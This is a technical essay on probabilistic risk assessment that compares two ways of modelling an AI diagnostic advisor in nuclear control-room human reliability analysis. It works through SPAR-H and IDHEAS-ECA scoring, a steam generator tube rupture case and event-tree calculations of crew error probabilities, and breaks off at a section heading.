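# Modelling an AI Advisor in Human Reliability Analysis: Interface Condition or Separate Agent

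## Human reliability analysis and where an AI advisor enters it

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying how people can fail at a safety-critical task and estimating how probable each failure is. Analysts use it in industries where a mistake can contribute to a major accident, above all for the control rooms of nuclear power plants. The best-known early method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), was published for that setting in 1983, and analysts still use its numbers, according to *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024). HRA results usually go into a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of a whole plant that combines equipment and human failures to estimate accident frequencies.

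An AI advisor is software that gives operators a judgement, such as a diagnosis or a recommended action, and leaves the decision to them. HRA has no settled way to model one. An analyst can treat the advisor as a feature of the control-room interface that makes operators more or less likely to fail, or as a separate agent that can itself fail. The choice determines which data the analyst needs and can change the risk estimate.

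### What an HRA estimates

The unit of analysis is the human failure event (HFE). The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined it in a 2013 glossary as a basic event in the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that represents the failure or unavailability of a component, system or function because someone failed to act or took the wrong action. A basic event is an element of the model that analysts do not break down further. The glossary distinguishes errors of omission, where a person leaves out a required action, from errors of commission, where a person performs a required action incorrectly or takes an unnecessary action that contributes to a failure.

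Not every mistake is a human failure event (HFE). If an operator misreads a gauge and corrects the reading a minute later with no harm to any system, no HFE has occurred. In *The Human Failure event*, Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022) give the example of a crew that misunderstands what is happening in the plant. The misunderstanding is the human error, and the incorrect diagnosis that follows from it is the HFE.

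HRA methods differ on how much work a single HFE should cover. Paglioni and colleagues find that SPAR-H, a widely used American method, lets analysts set the level themselves, so an HFE may be the failure of one task. IDHEAS, a newer method, breaks an HFE into a network of critical tasks and counts the failure of any of them as the HFE. Paglioni and colleagues propose reserving the term for the failed state of a whole objective, with tasks and functions beneath it. That would make analyses easier to compare but would not be enough to make them agree. In studies that compared thirteen HRA methods, the organisers gave every team the same HFEs, and the resulting probabilities still differed significantly, both between methods and between analysts who used the same one.

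Each HFE has a human error probability (HEP), the probability that the failure occurs on an occasion when the plant needs the action. Most methods begin with a standard value for the type of task and then adjust it for the conditions under which people would have to perform it. The conditions are performance-shaping factors (PSFs), such as training, stress, available time and the quality of the interface. In the simplest form each factor supplies a multiplier m:

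HEP = base probability × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

A multiplier above 1 raises the probability and one below 1 lowers it. In an invented example, a base probability of 0.01 with multipliers of 5 for poor procedures and 0.5 for very good training gives 0.025. The product can exceed 1 when several conditions are bad, so such a method also needs some correction or cap.

In SPAR-H, this multiplication is one step in a fixed routine. According to the NRC's guidance for its own risk analysts, the analyst decides whether the HFE involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the PSFs, calculates the modified HEP, accounts for dependence (the degree to which one failure makes another more likely) and checks the result against a minimum value. IDHEAS-ECA, a more recent NRC method, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and calculates the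 HEP from the ways each of these can fail and the conditions that affect them. An advisor that displays a diagnosis would mostly affect understanding and decision-making, so the analyst could at least say which parts of the crew's work it influences.

### From the HEP to an accident frequency

An HEP is of little use for estimating risk until it is placed in the PRA, usually in an event tree. The tree starts from an initiating event, which disturbs the plant and calls for a response. According to the NRC's *Event tree* entry, the tree branches into success and failure at each system that has a function to perform, and every path ends in safe recovery or core damage. Each failure in the event tree can have a fault tree beneath it, which traces the failure through AND and OR connections to the equipment faults and operator actions that would cause it. According to the NRC's *Fault tree* entry,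 analysts develop this tree until failure-rate data are available for the component or operator action.

Solving the trees yields cut sets, the combinations of failures that together cause the accident. A cut set is minimal if every failure in it is needed to cause the accident. In the NRC glossary's example, a plant loses its outside power supply and then all its emergency diesel generators, and those two failures are enough. Adding an independent failure of the electric cooling pumps makes the cut set no longer minimal, because the pumps cannot run without power anyway.

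Another example from the same glossary has five pumps in two systems. One system fails if pump A, B or C fails, and the other fails if D or E fails. The top event occurs if both systems fail. Each of the six minimal cut sets pairs one of A, B and C with one of D and E. If the pumps fail independently, the probability P of each cut set is the product of its two pumps' failure probabilities. Analysts commonly combine these into an upper bound on the probability of the top event, 1 minus the product of (1 − P) over all the cut sets.

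The bound is an approximation because it treats overlapping cut sets as if they were independent. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, describes the resulting double counting as very small when failure probabilities are below one in a thousand. In the pump example, the bound overshoots the exact answer by less than 0.2 per cent at a failure probability of 0.001 per pump, but at 0.3 per pump it gives about 0.43 where the exact answer is about 0.34. Most equipment failures are rare enough for this not to matter. Operators' failures under bad conditions may not be, and a crew that has just received a wrong diagnosis could plausibly have a high probability of failure.

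### The running case: a steam generator tube rupture

The example used below is an accident in a pressurized water reactor. In this design, radioactive water from the reactor flows under high pressure through the tubes of several steam generators. Each generator has 3,000 to 16,000 tubes, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Steam Generator Tube Issues*. The tubes heat clean water outside them, and the resulting steam turns the turbine. The tube walls are therefore one of the barriers between the reactor and the environment.

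In a steam generator tube rupture, a tube breaks and radioactive water flows into the clean secondary side. According to an archived NRC page, radioactivity could then escape directly to the atmosphere as steam. Tubes often leak before they burst, which gives the plant a chance to act early, but the NRC (2023) warns in its inspection guidance that a tube can burst with little or no leakage beforehand. The NRC notes that most plant PRAs include the accident as an initiating event and generally assume that it happens spontaneously and in only one tube.

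The crew must diagnose the accident from signs such as falling pressure in the reactor's cooling system, radiation in the steam lines and a rising water level in one generator. They must then isolate the damaged generator by closing off its steam lines and feedwater while the intact generators go on removing heat. The HFE is "crew fails to isolate the damaged generator in time". This is an objective in the sense of Paglioni and colleagues, and the diagnosis is a function within it. An analyst could instead make the diagnosis a separate HFE, and the advisor would then act on that event alone.

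A simplified cut set for core damage has three members: the tube ruptures, the crew fails to isolate the generator, and the later effort to cool and depressurise the reactor fails as well. Let f be the frequency of ruptures per year, h0 the HEP with no advisor, and c the probability that the later effort fails given the other two. The cut set contributes

f × h0 × c

to the yearly frequency of core damage. The HEP enters as a plain factor, so if f and c stay fixed, whatever halves or doubles it halves or doubles this contribution. The later effort also depends on the crew, however, and a crew that has misunderstood the accident once may go on misunderstanding it, so c is unlikely to be independent of the earlier failure.

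The AI advisor in this example is a machine-learning system that reads the plant's instruments and displays a diagnosis of the accident type and the affected generator. The operators keep their own instruments and written procedures, and they still make the decision. If the display shows another accident with some of the same signs, such as a leak inside the reactor building, the crew might never isolate any generator. If it shows the right accident but the wrong generator, the crew might isolate an intact one. That would be an error of commission, and it would be worse than delay because the plant would lose a good generator while the damaged one kept leaking.

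### Advisors in control rooms in 2025 and 2026

According to Andreas Bye, advisors of this kind were still being proposed and researched in mid-2026. Bye works in the Halden project, an international research programme in Norway under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) reviews where AI might be used in operating a nuclear plant and names no plant whose crew takes diagnoses from an AI system. This is one researcher's overview rather than a census of plants, but he is close to the field.

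Fault diagnosis is the most discussed of the three kinds of advisor that come up most often. Bye reports that many people discuss using large language models to help operators understand the state of the plant. He lists as open questions whether such a model would always have to be right, and whether it should present final diagnoses or only help the crew explore possible causes. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes real-time guidance to operators as something AI can support, but it is a review of research and does not establish that any control room has such guidance.

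Computerised procedures take operators through the steps on a screen. Bye treats AI versions, from semi-automated to more fully automated, as a possibility, but software can present a procedure without AI, so a plant with a computerised procedure system does not necessarily have an AI advisor. Language-model assistants have come furthest outside the control room. Bye says people have used them quite extensively over the last couple of years to search and sort reports of past events, and that nuclear plants, like other industries, use machine learning to decide when equipment needs maintenance. In both uses, an engineer reads the output and has time to check it. Bye also describes how the event-report search could enter the control room, if someone connected it to a system that advises operators during an event. It would then raise the same regulatory concerns as any advisory system in the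 control loop.

Two years earlier, Skogstad and colleagues had similarly observed that, apart from the car industry, industries with major accident potential were not among the early adopters of AI, though they thought suitable applications likely. Analysts therefore have little or no operating experience to draw on, and must get numbers for an advisor's errors, or for crews' responses to them, from other sources.

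### Two places to write the advisor into the model

In the tube rupture case, the analyst can represent the advisor as an interface condition by including it in the PSF for the interface. A clear and usually correct display would count as a good interface and lower the HEP, and a confusing one would raise it. The cut set keeps its three members, and only the value of h0 changes. Existing methods allow this, since SPAR-H's interface factor already includes the adequacy of software. However, Skogstad and colleagues object that nobody set the values in these methods with AI in mind.

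Alternatively, in the separate-agent representation, "advice wrong" is an event with its own probability, and the analyst estimates the crew's failure separately for right and wrong advice. This adds cut sets in which the wrong diagnosis appears by name. It also lets the analyst use the PRA's importance measures, which show how much each basic event matters to the total. One of them, risk achievement worth, is the increase in risk if a feature of the plant always failed. If the advisor has its own event, rather than being part of a PSF, the analyst can calculate this directly by making the advice always wrong and solving the model again.

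Bye raises a version of the same question, whether analysts can treat the AI by itself or should analyse people and AI as one system. He grants that digital systems and automation may bring new failure modes, but suggests that AI perhaps adds none beyond those, because what matters is the human's role in relation to the technology and most modern HRA methods start from the human. This is partly right, but the human's role itself depends on how the technology fails. Checking a display that is wrong at random is a different job from checking one that is wrong mainly in the rare accidents where the crew most needs help, and a single rating for interface quality does not distinguish them.

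His figures show why the difference could matter. He writes that developers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. The two numbers measure different things, and an advisor need not come close to the one-in-a-million rate if the safety claim depends on something else. In the tube rupture case it depends on the crew, who would have to catch the advisor's wrong diagnoses.

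Analysts usually stop developing a fault tree where the data stop. If nobody has a failure rate for the advisor in a tube rupture, this rule favours leaving the advisor inside the crew's HEP instead of modelling it as a separate event. But an HEP that includes the advisor needs data too. An analyst who rates the interface as "good" because of the display is making assumptions about how often the advisor's diagnosis is right and what the crew does when it is wrong, and a reviewer cannot see either assumption.

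## Representing the advisor as an interface condition

An analyst who represents an AI advisor as an interface condition scores it the same way as a new alarm screen or control panel. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide which factor the advisor belongs to and how much credit or penalty it deserves. The methods leave more of this to the analyst's judgment than their worksheets suggest.

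### Scoring the tube rupture in SPAR-H

SPAR-H has two starting values. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883, which Gertman and colleagues wrote for the NRC in 2005, sets a nominal HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Eight factors adjust these values: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (which includes the human-machine interface, or HMI), fitness for duty, and work processes. A display that gives the crew a diagnosis fits most naturally under ergonomics, which has these levels:

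| Rating of the interface | Multiplier | Diagnosis HEP if all other factors are nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 10 | 0.1 |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.005 |

"Good" means that the design supplies the needed information in a way that reduces the opportunities for error. If the advisor's display is clear and usually right, the analyst can assign this level for the tube rupture, and the diagnosis HEP falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The cut set's contribution to core damage becomes f × 0.005 × c, half its earlier value. The crew must also close the right valves, and a diagnosis display does not help with that. If the event covers both diagnosis and action, the action HEP stays at 0.001 and the total falls from 0.011 to 0.006, a reduction of about 45%.

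The manual also has an entry for "insufficient information", with a multiplier of 1. An analyst who does not know how the advisor will affect the crew can select this entry and get the same number as for an ordinary control room.

The same advisor can receive different credit in different plants, because the credit depends on the control room's existing interface rating. If a plant with modern screens already has a "good" rating, the advisor receives no credit because no higher level exists. In a plant with poor panels, an analyst who decides that the advisor makes up for them can raise the rating to "nominal" and cut the HEP tenfold.

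SPAR-H has a correction for bad conditions that pile up. When three or more factors have multipliers above 1, the analyst replaces plain multiplication with

HEP = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

where N is the nominal HEP and C is the product of all the multipliers. Suppose the rupture comes with high stress (2), a moderately complex diagnosis (2) and a poorly trained crew (10). C is 40, and the formula gives 0.29 where multiplication would give 0.4. Adding a "good" advisor brings C down to 20 and the HEP to 0.17. The advisor now removes about 42% of the HEP instead of half, because the correction flattens the effect of every factor as the total climbs towards 1.

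Switching between the two rules can also lower the calculated HEP when the crew's task becomes harder. A misleading display (50) under high stress (2) gives a C of 100 and, by plain multiplication, an HEP of 1. If the diagnosis is also moderately complex (2), there are three negative factors, so the correction applies and the HEP drops to 0.67. This matters for advisors because the rating for a misleading display is one of the few ordinary ratings severe enough to cause the drop.

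### Scoring it in Petro-HRA and IDHEAS-ECA

In Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry, the advisor similarly fits under the HMI factor. Skogstad and colleagues quote a definition of this factor that covers the quality of software and monitor layout, along with the controls and workstations through which operators receive information. The method's teamwork factor could also matter if analysts come to see the advisor as more like a colleague.

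IDHEAS-ECA works differently enough that the same advisor gets a different score. According to the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, its 2022 manual, three factors set a base HEP for each part of the crew's thinking: how familiar the scenario is, how available and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other seventeen factors, including the interface, supply weights. For each way of failing, such as a failure to understand the situation, the calculation is

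HEP = [1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃)] × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …] / Re

where the b values are the base HEPs, the W values are the weights, and Re is a credit for the crew's chance to recover from the error.

In IDHEAS-ECA, the best interface rating describes a well-designed interface that supports the task, and it has a weight of 1. A good display therefore gets no credit as an interface, whereas SPAR-H would halve the HEP. An analyst who believes the advisor helps has to claim the benefit elsewhere, most plausibly by arguing that the advisor makes the diagnosis less complex. The entries below all come from the manual, but matching them to the tube rupture is a matter of judgement.

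| Reading of the advisor in the tube rupture | Entry in IDHEAS-ECA | Probability of failing to understand |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor, and several possible accidents to tell apart | Complexity: outcome has multiple states | 0.01 |
| The display makes the diagnosis straightforward | All three base factors at "no impact" | 0.001 |
| The display makes it straightforward, but the crew cannot predict how the software behaves | Weight of 2 for a non-transparent system | 0.002 |
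| The crew also cannot tell how the software fails | Second weight of 2 | 0.003 |
| The display conflicts with the crew's own instruments | Conflicts in key information, or conflicting cues | 0.05 or 0.1 |
| The display misleads the crew on the key information | Extremely unreliable information | 0.3 |

The credit here can reach a factor of ten, five times what SPAR-H allows, but it can also be zero. Crews train on tube ruptures, so an analyst may reasonably rate the diagnosis as straightforward without any advisor, in which case the HEP is already at the method's lowest value.

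The manual's worksheet creates a different risk. For actions in the main control room, it offers ready-made wording that analysts may use to justify "no impact" for both the interface and the transparency of the instruments. The justification for transparency is that training should make the system's response clear to the operators. That is a fair assumption about a pressure gauge, but an analyst who copies it into a worksheet for a machine-learning diagnosis system rules out, without examining it, the possibility that the crew cannot tell when the system is wrong.

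### Which factor should take the advisor

Skogstad and colleagues list four factors in the existing methods that an analyst could use to represent an AI system. The obvious choice is the HMI factor. The analyst could instead use task complexity, or training, on the grounds that what matters is whether operators know how to work with the system. The fourth is teamwork, which would suit an AI that people treat more like a person than like software, though Skogstad and colleagues thought that sounded like science fiction in 2024.

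These choices can change the HEP in opposite directions. A display that names the accident makes diagnosis simpler if the crew accepts it, but adds another source to reconcile if they check it. Training can lower the HEP if the plant has drilled its crews in using the advisor, or raise it if they have never seen the advisor fail.

Because they object to the existing values, Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and new factors designed for AI systems. New factors would need supporting data, which operating experience cannot yet supply. A new factor would still produce one rating per scenario. A team could calibrate it well by running crews in a simulator with an advisor that is wrong as often as the real one, but the resulting average would hold for that advisor in that scenario only until the vendor updated the software. Skogstad and colleagues raise the same difficulty for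 systems that keep learning in use, because any analysis of how people interact with them soon goes out of date. They also ask whether static methods are worth extending, and suggest that simulation-based HRA may be better.

### The case for this representation

The best reason to keep the advisor inside the crew's HEP is Bye's argument that the human's role towards the technology matters more than how it was built. If two diagnosis aids had the same screen, accuracy and mistakes, but one ran on hand-written rules and the other on a neural network, the crew's job would be the same with either, and an analyst would have no reason to assign different HEPs. The structure of the newer methods also supports Bye. IDHEAS-ECA, for example, divides the crew's work into functions that exist whatever is on the screen. In the draft NRC report *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability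 Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra call the IDHEAS methods human-centred and therefore expandable to novel situations.

The thought experiment works only because the two aids make the same mistakes, which real aids probably would not. Bye writes that machine-learning software can to some extent be treated as deterministic, since engineers can check that it gives the same output for the same input, while large language models can hallucinate and so nobody can trust them completely. He also describes miscalibrated trust, where a user relies on a system that gives wrong answers or distrusts one that is always right. Both points concern the human's role and depend on how the particular system fails.

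His other claim, that AI may add no failure modes beyond those of automation, does not establish that the existing factors are good enough, even if it is true. The multipliers would also have to reflect the failure modes of automation already. There is reason to doubt that they do, because Xing and colleagues report that many conventional HRA methods lack the data to support applications to digital instrumentation and control.

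This representation also takes little work. The analyst changes one rating, adds no events or cut sets, and does not need to estimate how often the advisor is wrong. This simplicity is most useful when the event contributes little to the plant's risk. An analyst can rate the interface as misleading, or set the crew's HEP to 1, and solve the PRA again. If the core damage frequency hardly changes, that event does not need a finer model of the advisor's effect, and a reviewer can follow the reasoning quickly. However, the test covers only failures already in the PRA. It can miss a crew isolating the intact generator because the display indicated the wrong one, since the original model may have no event for that.

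Keeping the advisor in the interface factor also keeps the PRA consistent with earlier versions. The event names stay the same, the rules for dependence still apply, and the plant can compare its risk before and after installing the advisor. This is an advantage for a regulator who has reviewed the same model for years. But the comparison is less precise than it looks, because HRA results vary widely between methods and analysts. When a safety case depends on a human error probability being 0.005 rather than 0.01, the reviewer may reasonably ask whether a second analyst would have reached the same rating.

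### Credit for a good interface and no term for wrong advice

On the SPAR-H worksheet, the analyst must choose between a level for a good interface and a level for a misleading one. An advisor can be either, depending on whether its diagnosis is right, and the analyst does not know in advance whether it will be.

A "good" rating is safe only if wrong diagnoses are rare, and SPAR-H's values suggest how rare. If the crew's HEP is 0.005 when the display is right and 0.5 when it misleads, a display that misleads in one rupture out of a hundred brings the average back to about 0.01, which cancels the credit for the rating. The value of 0.5 may be too harsh, because the operators still have their own instruments, and only experiments with wrong advice could settle the figure. But an analyst can write down 0.005 without considering how often the display misleads, and one multiplier cannot record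 that rate. This limitation becomes clear when the advisor's errors are modelled as separate events.

A "good" rating can also be based on evidence that doesn't match the event being analysed. A vendor might report that the system diagnoses 99% of simulated accidents correctly, but that figure may come mostly from cases easier than the one the HEP is for, such as a tube rupture with a failed radiation monitor.

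Reliance makes the problem worse over time. Skogstad and colleagues describe how operators who depend on an improving AI system may lose skill, confidence and critical oversight, until they in effect stop taking part in decisions they are supposed to help make. They expect analysts to be too optimistic about situations in which people very rarely act but must still take control. The nominal 0.01 applies to a crew that diagnoses accidents for itself. After ten years with a reliable advisor, the crew may no longer fit that description, but a rating made in the year of installation would still halve the 0.01.

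### Counting the same benefit twice

Because the advisor could fit under several factors, an analyst can credit it under more than one. Suppose the display is clear, so the interface is "good" (0.5). It names the accident, so the analyst rates the diagnosis as "obvious", which SPAR-H allows with a multiplier of 0.1. The crew has practised with it at length, so training is "high" (0.5). The result is

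0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00025

which is forty times below nominal. Most of the reduction comes from one fact, that the screen displays a diagnosis. The "obvious" rating is especially doubtful here. The SPAR-H manual intends it for cases where converging information makes a problem very hard to misdiagnose, and an advisor that reads the same instruments as the crew adds little independent confirmation. If a sensor is wrong, the advisor and the operators can both be wrong because of it.

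A more sceptical analyst could keep the "good" interface, rate the diagnosis as moderately complex (2) because the crew must weigh the display against the instruments, and rate training as low (10) because nobody has practised with a faulty advisor. That gives 0.1, which is 400 times the optimistic result for the same advisor and accident, even though both analysts followed the method's rules.

The methods offer little protection, because most of them treat the factors as independent. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) examines the basis for this. The group, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reviewed the main methods for the NRC and interviewed eight people who had developed or researched them. All but one of the developers believed that the factors probably depend on one another. They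 generally attributed the form of their own calculation, often multiplication, to historical convention. Baweja and colleagues found that papers testing how the effects combine seemed to favour adding them, and they called for experiments that vary three factors at a time.

IDHEAS-ECA adds the amounts by which its weights exceed 1, so two weights of 2 combine to 3, whereas multiplying them would give 4. Adding slows the growth of penalties, but an analyst can still count the same benefit twice. For example, an analyst could argue that the advisor makes the diagnosis less complex and also claim recovery credit, Re, because the advisor gives the crew a second chance to notice a mistaken diagnosis. The NRC asks analysts to choose and justify their own values for Re, so reviewers have no standard value to check them against.

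### Multipliers without data

In 2007 Boring and Blackman documented the sources of the SPAR-H multipliers, most of which trace back to THERP. These sources are respectable, but none of them involves software that gives operators a diagnosis that may be wrong.

IDHEAS-ECA has a more recent database, and its manual describes the gaps. The developers used a weight of 1.1 as a placeholder where research indicates that a condition harms performance but gives no figures. They used 1.2 where studies contain performance data that cannot be converted into error rates. The NRC warns that the true effect could be smaller or larger.

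One of these placeholders belongs to the condition that a system "does not behave as intended under special conditions", which closely describes an advisor that works well in ordinary operation and fails in a rare accident. Its weight on understanding is 1.1, so an analyst who identifies the problem and enters it in the right row raises the HEP by only a tenth. The entry for misleading key information, by contrast, sets a base HEP of 0.3. The advisor's estimated effect on crew failure therefore depends heavily on which row the analyst thinks describes it.

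### Flight 302 and the missing half of the model

An analysis of an aviation accident illustrates what happens when a model has entries only for people. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) applies an HRA method called Phoenix to Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019. Soon after take-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, failed and read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never read above 15.3. The aircraft's MCAS software, which pushed the nose down when that angle was too high, relied on the faulty sensor alone. It activated four times, and the crew could not recover from the last activation.

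Unlike an AI advisor, MCAS acted on the aircraft directly. The pilots had to overcome a machine that was moving the controls, whereas a control-room crew would have to reject a wrong diagnosis. MCAS was also conventional flight-control software with no machine learning. The case is therefore evidence about how analysts model such accidents, but not about how often people accept bad advice.

Jafarli and Al-Douri divided the pilots' response into five tasks, taken from the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, and identified eight human failure events in them. These events involved seven ways a crew can fail, which occurred thirteen times in total, nine of them in carrying out actions. The researchers then used a Bayesian network, a model of how causes combine to produce an outcome, to estimate how conditions raised the probability of each failure. High stress and degraded attention, for example,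 raised the chance of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008. They treated the pilots' poor training on the aircraft, which had not covered MCAS, as one of these conditions.

This analysis includes no probabilities for the faulty sensor or the software that relied on it. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave the failure modes of AI systems and the probability of their errors to future work, and say that analysts should eventually combine them with HRA. This omission matters less for an accident that has already happened. Skogstad and colleagues point out that including AI is much easier in a retrospective analysis, because the analyst already knows how every system behaved. A PRA has to estimate the risk of accidents that have not happened, where the machine's behaviour is one of the unknowns.

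The gap also means that some improvements don't change the calculated error probabilities. If Boeing had made the software compare both sensors, the erroneous activations might never have started, but every crew probability in the analysis would be the same, because each one applies to pilots already facing the malfunction. The tube rupture model has a similar limitation when the advisor is only an interface rating. If the analyst had rated the interface as "good" from the start, the HEP would stay at 0.005 even if the vendor cut the advisor's rate of wrong diagnoses from one in twenty to one in a thousand.

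## Representing the advisor's errors as separate events

When wrong advice is modelled as a separate event, a vendor's improvement to the advisor does change the model's result. The analyst enters the lower probability of a wrong diagnosis, solves the PRA again and gets a lower core damage frequency. Modelling the errors separately takes more work than rating the interface, because the analyst must decide which failures to model and needs at least three numbers instead of one.

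### The failure events an advisor adds

Most of the list comes from asking whether the advice is right and whether the operators follow it. An unsigned web page on plant risk models, *PSA Integration*, combines the answers into four branches and treats two as potential errors, following wrong advice and overriding right advice. A companion page, *Human Reliability Analysis*, adds a third event, accepting hallucinated information as fact. For a diagnosis display, this overlaps with the first event because a hallucinated diagnosis is a wrong diagnosis, so an analyst who entered both would count the same failure twice.

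The four branches leave out the case where operators wait for an advisor that displays its diagnosis late or not at all. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe a similar habit among clinicians who read breast X-rays with a tool that marks suspicious areas. A clinician who would otherwise have recalled a patient because of a borderline feature may hold off until the marks appear. In a control room, the crew might see radiation rising in a steam line and wait for the display to name the accident.

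Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024), in *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*, draw on work about automated vehicles and ships, where an operator sometimes has to take over from the automation. The operator only has to respond if the system raises an alert, but has to notice the problem first if the system does not detect its own failure. The operator's failure probability therefore needs to be different when the advisor displays "no diagnosis" than when its screen has frozen on an earlier result.

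Crews can also fail after correct advice without rejecting it, for example by accepting the diagnosis and then closing the wrong valves. Alberdi and colleagues add that a tool designed to miss less usually raises more false prompts. Sorting through these takes users' time and attention, so they can do worse even on cases where the tool is correct.

For the tube rupture, the list looks like this:

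| Advisor's display | Crew's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong accident | Accepts it | No generator isolated in time |
| Right accident, wrong generator | Accepts it | Crew isolates an intact generator |
| Right diagnosis | Rejects it, or loses time checking it | Isolation late or missing |
| No diagnosis, or a late one | Waits for it | Isolation late |

Researchers on automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid displays instead of checking it, call both of the first two rows errors of commission, because operators acted on wrong advice. They use "error of omission" for a failure to act because the tool gave no prompt. In the PRA, the first row is an error of omission, since the crew never performs the isolation, and only the second is an error of commission. An analyst who takes error rates from psychology experiments therefore has to convert them to the PRA's categories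 before entering them in the model.

### The four-path tree

The simplest tree has two branch points. At the first, the advice is right with probability 1 − w or wrong with probability w. At the second, the crew succeeds or fails. Its failure probability is hR after right advice and hW after wrong advice. Two of the four paths end in failure, and adding them gives

HEP = (1 − w)·hR + w·hW

The second branch point differs from the one in *PSA Integration*, where operators follow or override the advice and overriding wrong advice counts as a success. But a crew that rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one in the time left. If the crew accepts the wrong diagnosis with probability a, and fails after rejecting it with probability k, then hW = a + (1 − a)·k. For example, if a is 0.28 and k is 0.03, hW is about 0.3.

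The values below are illustrative. The HEP without an advisor, h0, is 0.01, as for a nominal diagnosis in SPAR-H. Correct advice lowers it to hR = 0.002, and wrong advice raises it to hW = 0.3. In the first scenario, the advisor is wrong in 2% of tube ruptures. In the second, a failed sensor raises this to 20%.

| Path | Probability | w = 0.02 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right, crew succeeds | (1 − w)(1 − hR) | 0.97804 | 0.7984 |
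| Advice right, crew fails | (1 − w)·hR | 0.00196 | 0.0016 |
| Advice wrong, crew succeeds | w·(1 − hW) | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| Advice wrong, crew fails | w·hW | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| **HEP (both failure paths)** | | **0.00796** | **0.0616** |

In the first scenario, the advisor lowers the HEP by about a fifth, from 0.01 to 0.00796. Wrong advice accounts for about 75% of the remaining HEP, although the advisor is wrong in only one rupture in fifty. In the second scenario, the HEP is six times the unaided value, and wrong advice accounts for 97% of it.

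The advisor stops helping where the HEP equals h0, which happens at

w = (h0 − hR) / (hW − hR) = 0.008 / 0.298 ≈ 0.027

With these numbers, an advisor that is right 97% of the time does slightly more harm than good. However, the comparison is fair only if h0 comes from the same scenario, because a failed sensor can mislead an unaided crew too. If that raised h0 to 0.05 and the other values stayed the same, the break-even point would rise to about 0.16. The advisor would still do harm at w = 0.2, but much less than a comparison with h0 = 0.01 suggests.

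The formula is older than the current interest in AI. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used it for clinicians who read breast X-rays with a computer aid. They rearranged it in a way that helps in the control room:

HEP = hR + w·t, where t = hW − hR

They call t an importance index because it measures how much the crew's result depends on whether the advisor is right. In the tube rupture t is 0.298, so each extra percentage point of wrong advice adds about 0.003 to the HEP. The rearrangement also shows that improving the advisor alone cannot bring the HEP below hR.

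Strigini and colleagues warn that the straight line holds only for small changes in w. People who notice that the machine has become more reliable may check it less, which raises hW and steepens the line. They thought this unlikely in their case, since cancers are rare among the women screened and a clinician would seldom see the tool miss one. Tube ruptures are rarer still, but crews might form their opinion of an advisor from its daily performance on easier problems, so its behaviour in ordinary operation could change hW for the accident.

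#### Bounding the answer when data are missing

Because evidence is lacking on how crews use such systems, *PSA Integration* recommends starting with pessimistic values and checking whether the advisor still brings a net benefit. The most pessimistic hW is 1, meaning that the crew always fails after wrong advice. The break-even w then drops to 0.008, so an advisor that is wrong in fewer than 0.8% of tube ruptures would help however the crew responds to wrong advice, provided that right advice lowers the HEP to 0.002.

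At w = 0.02 the pessimistic HEP is about 0.022, twice the unaided value, so the analyst needs evidence that hW is below about 0.40. At w = 0.2 the crew could fail in no more than about 4% of the cases in which it receives wrong advice. The plant can use these thresholds to determine which experiment it needs and how good the result has to be.

#### Adding silence and the wrong generator

A third branch covers an advisor that gives no diagnosis. Suppose this happens in 5% of ruptures, that crews wait for the display, and that their HEP in that case is 0.02 because of the lost time. With w still at 0.02, right advice has a probability of 0.93 and the total is

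0.93 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00886

If the analyst classed silence as wrong advice, the same 5% would raise the HEP to 0.023, while ignoring the silence would leave it at 0.00796. Vendors who report an accuracy figure should therefore state how they counted the cases in which the system gave no answer.

Wrong advice may also need to be split into separate events, because two wrong diagnoses may lead to different accidents. Suppose the 2% consists of 1.5% where the display names the wrong accident and 0.5% where it names the wrong generator, and hW is 0.3 for both. Naming the wrong generator contributes 0.0015, or 19% of the HEP. But a crew that isolates the intact generator has lost equipment that the later cooldown needs. If this makes the cooldown five times as likely to fail, the wrong-generator path accounts for 54% of the cut sets' contribution to core damage. Multiplying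 one HEP by one probability for the later failure would miss this.

In the PRA, the tree splits the single cut set for the rupture into several. One contains the rupture, the wrong advice, the crew's failure after wrong advice and the failure of the later effort. If the analyst then assumes the advice is always wrong, the HEP rises to 0.3, about 38 times its value at w = 0.02, and this part of the core damage frequency rises with it if everything else stays fixed. If the advice is always right, the HEP falls to 0.002. A crew would soon stop trusting an advisor that was always wrong, so the factor of 38 is useful for ranking the event's importance but does not predict what would happen.

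### One multiplier for the same result

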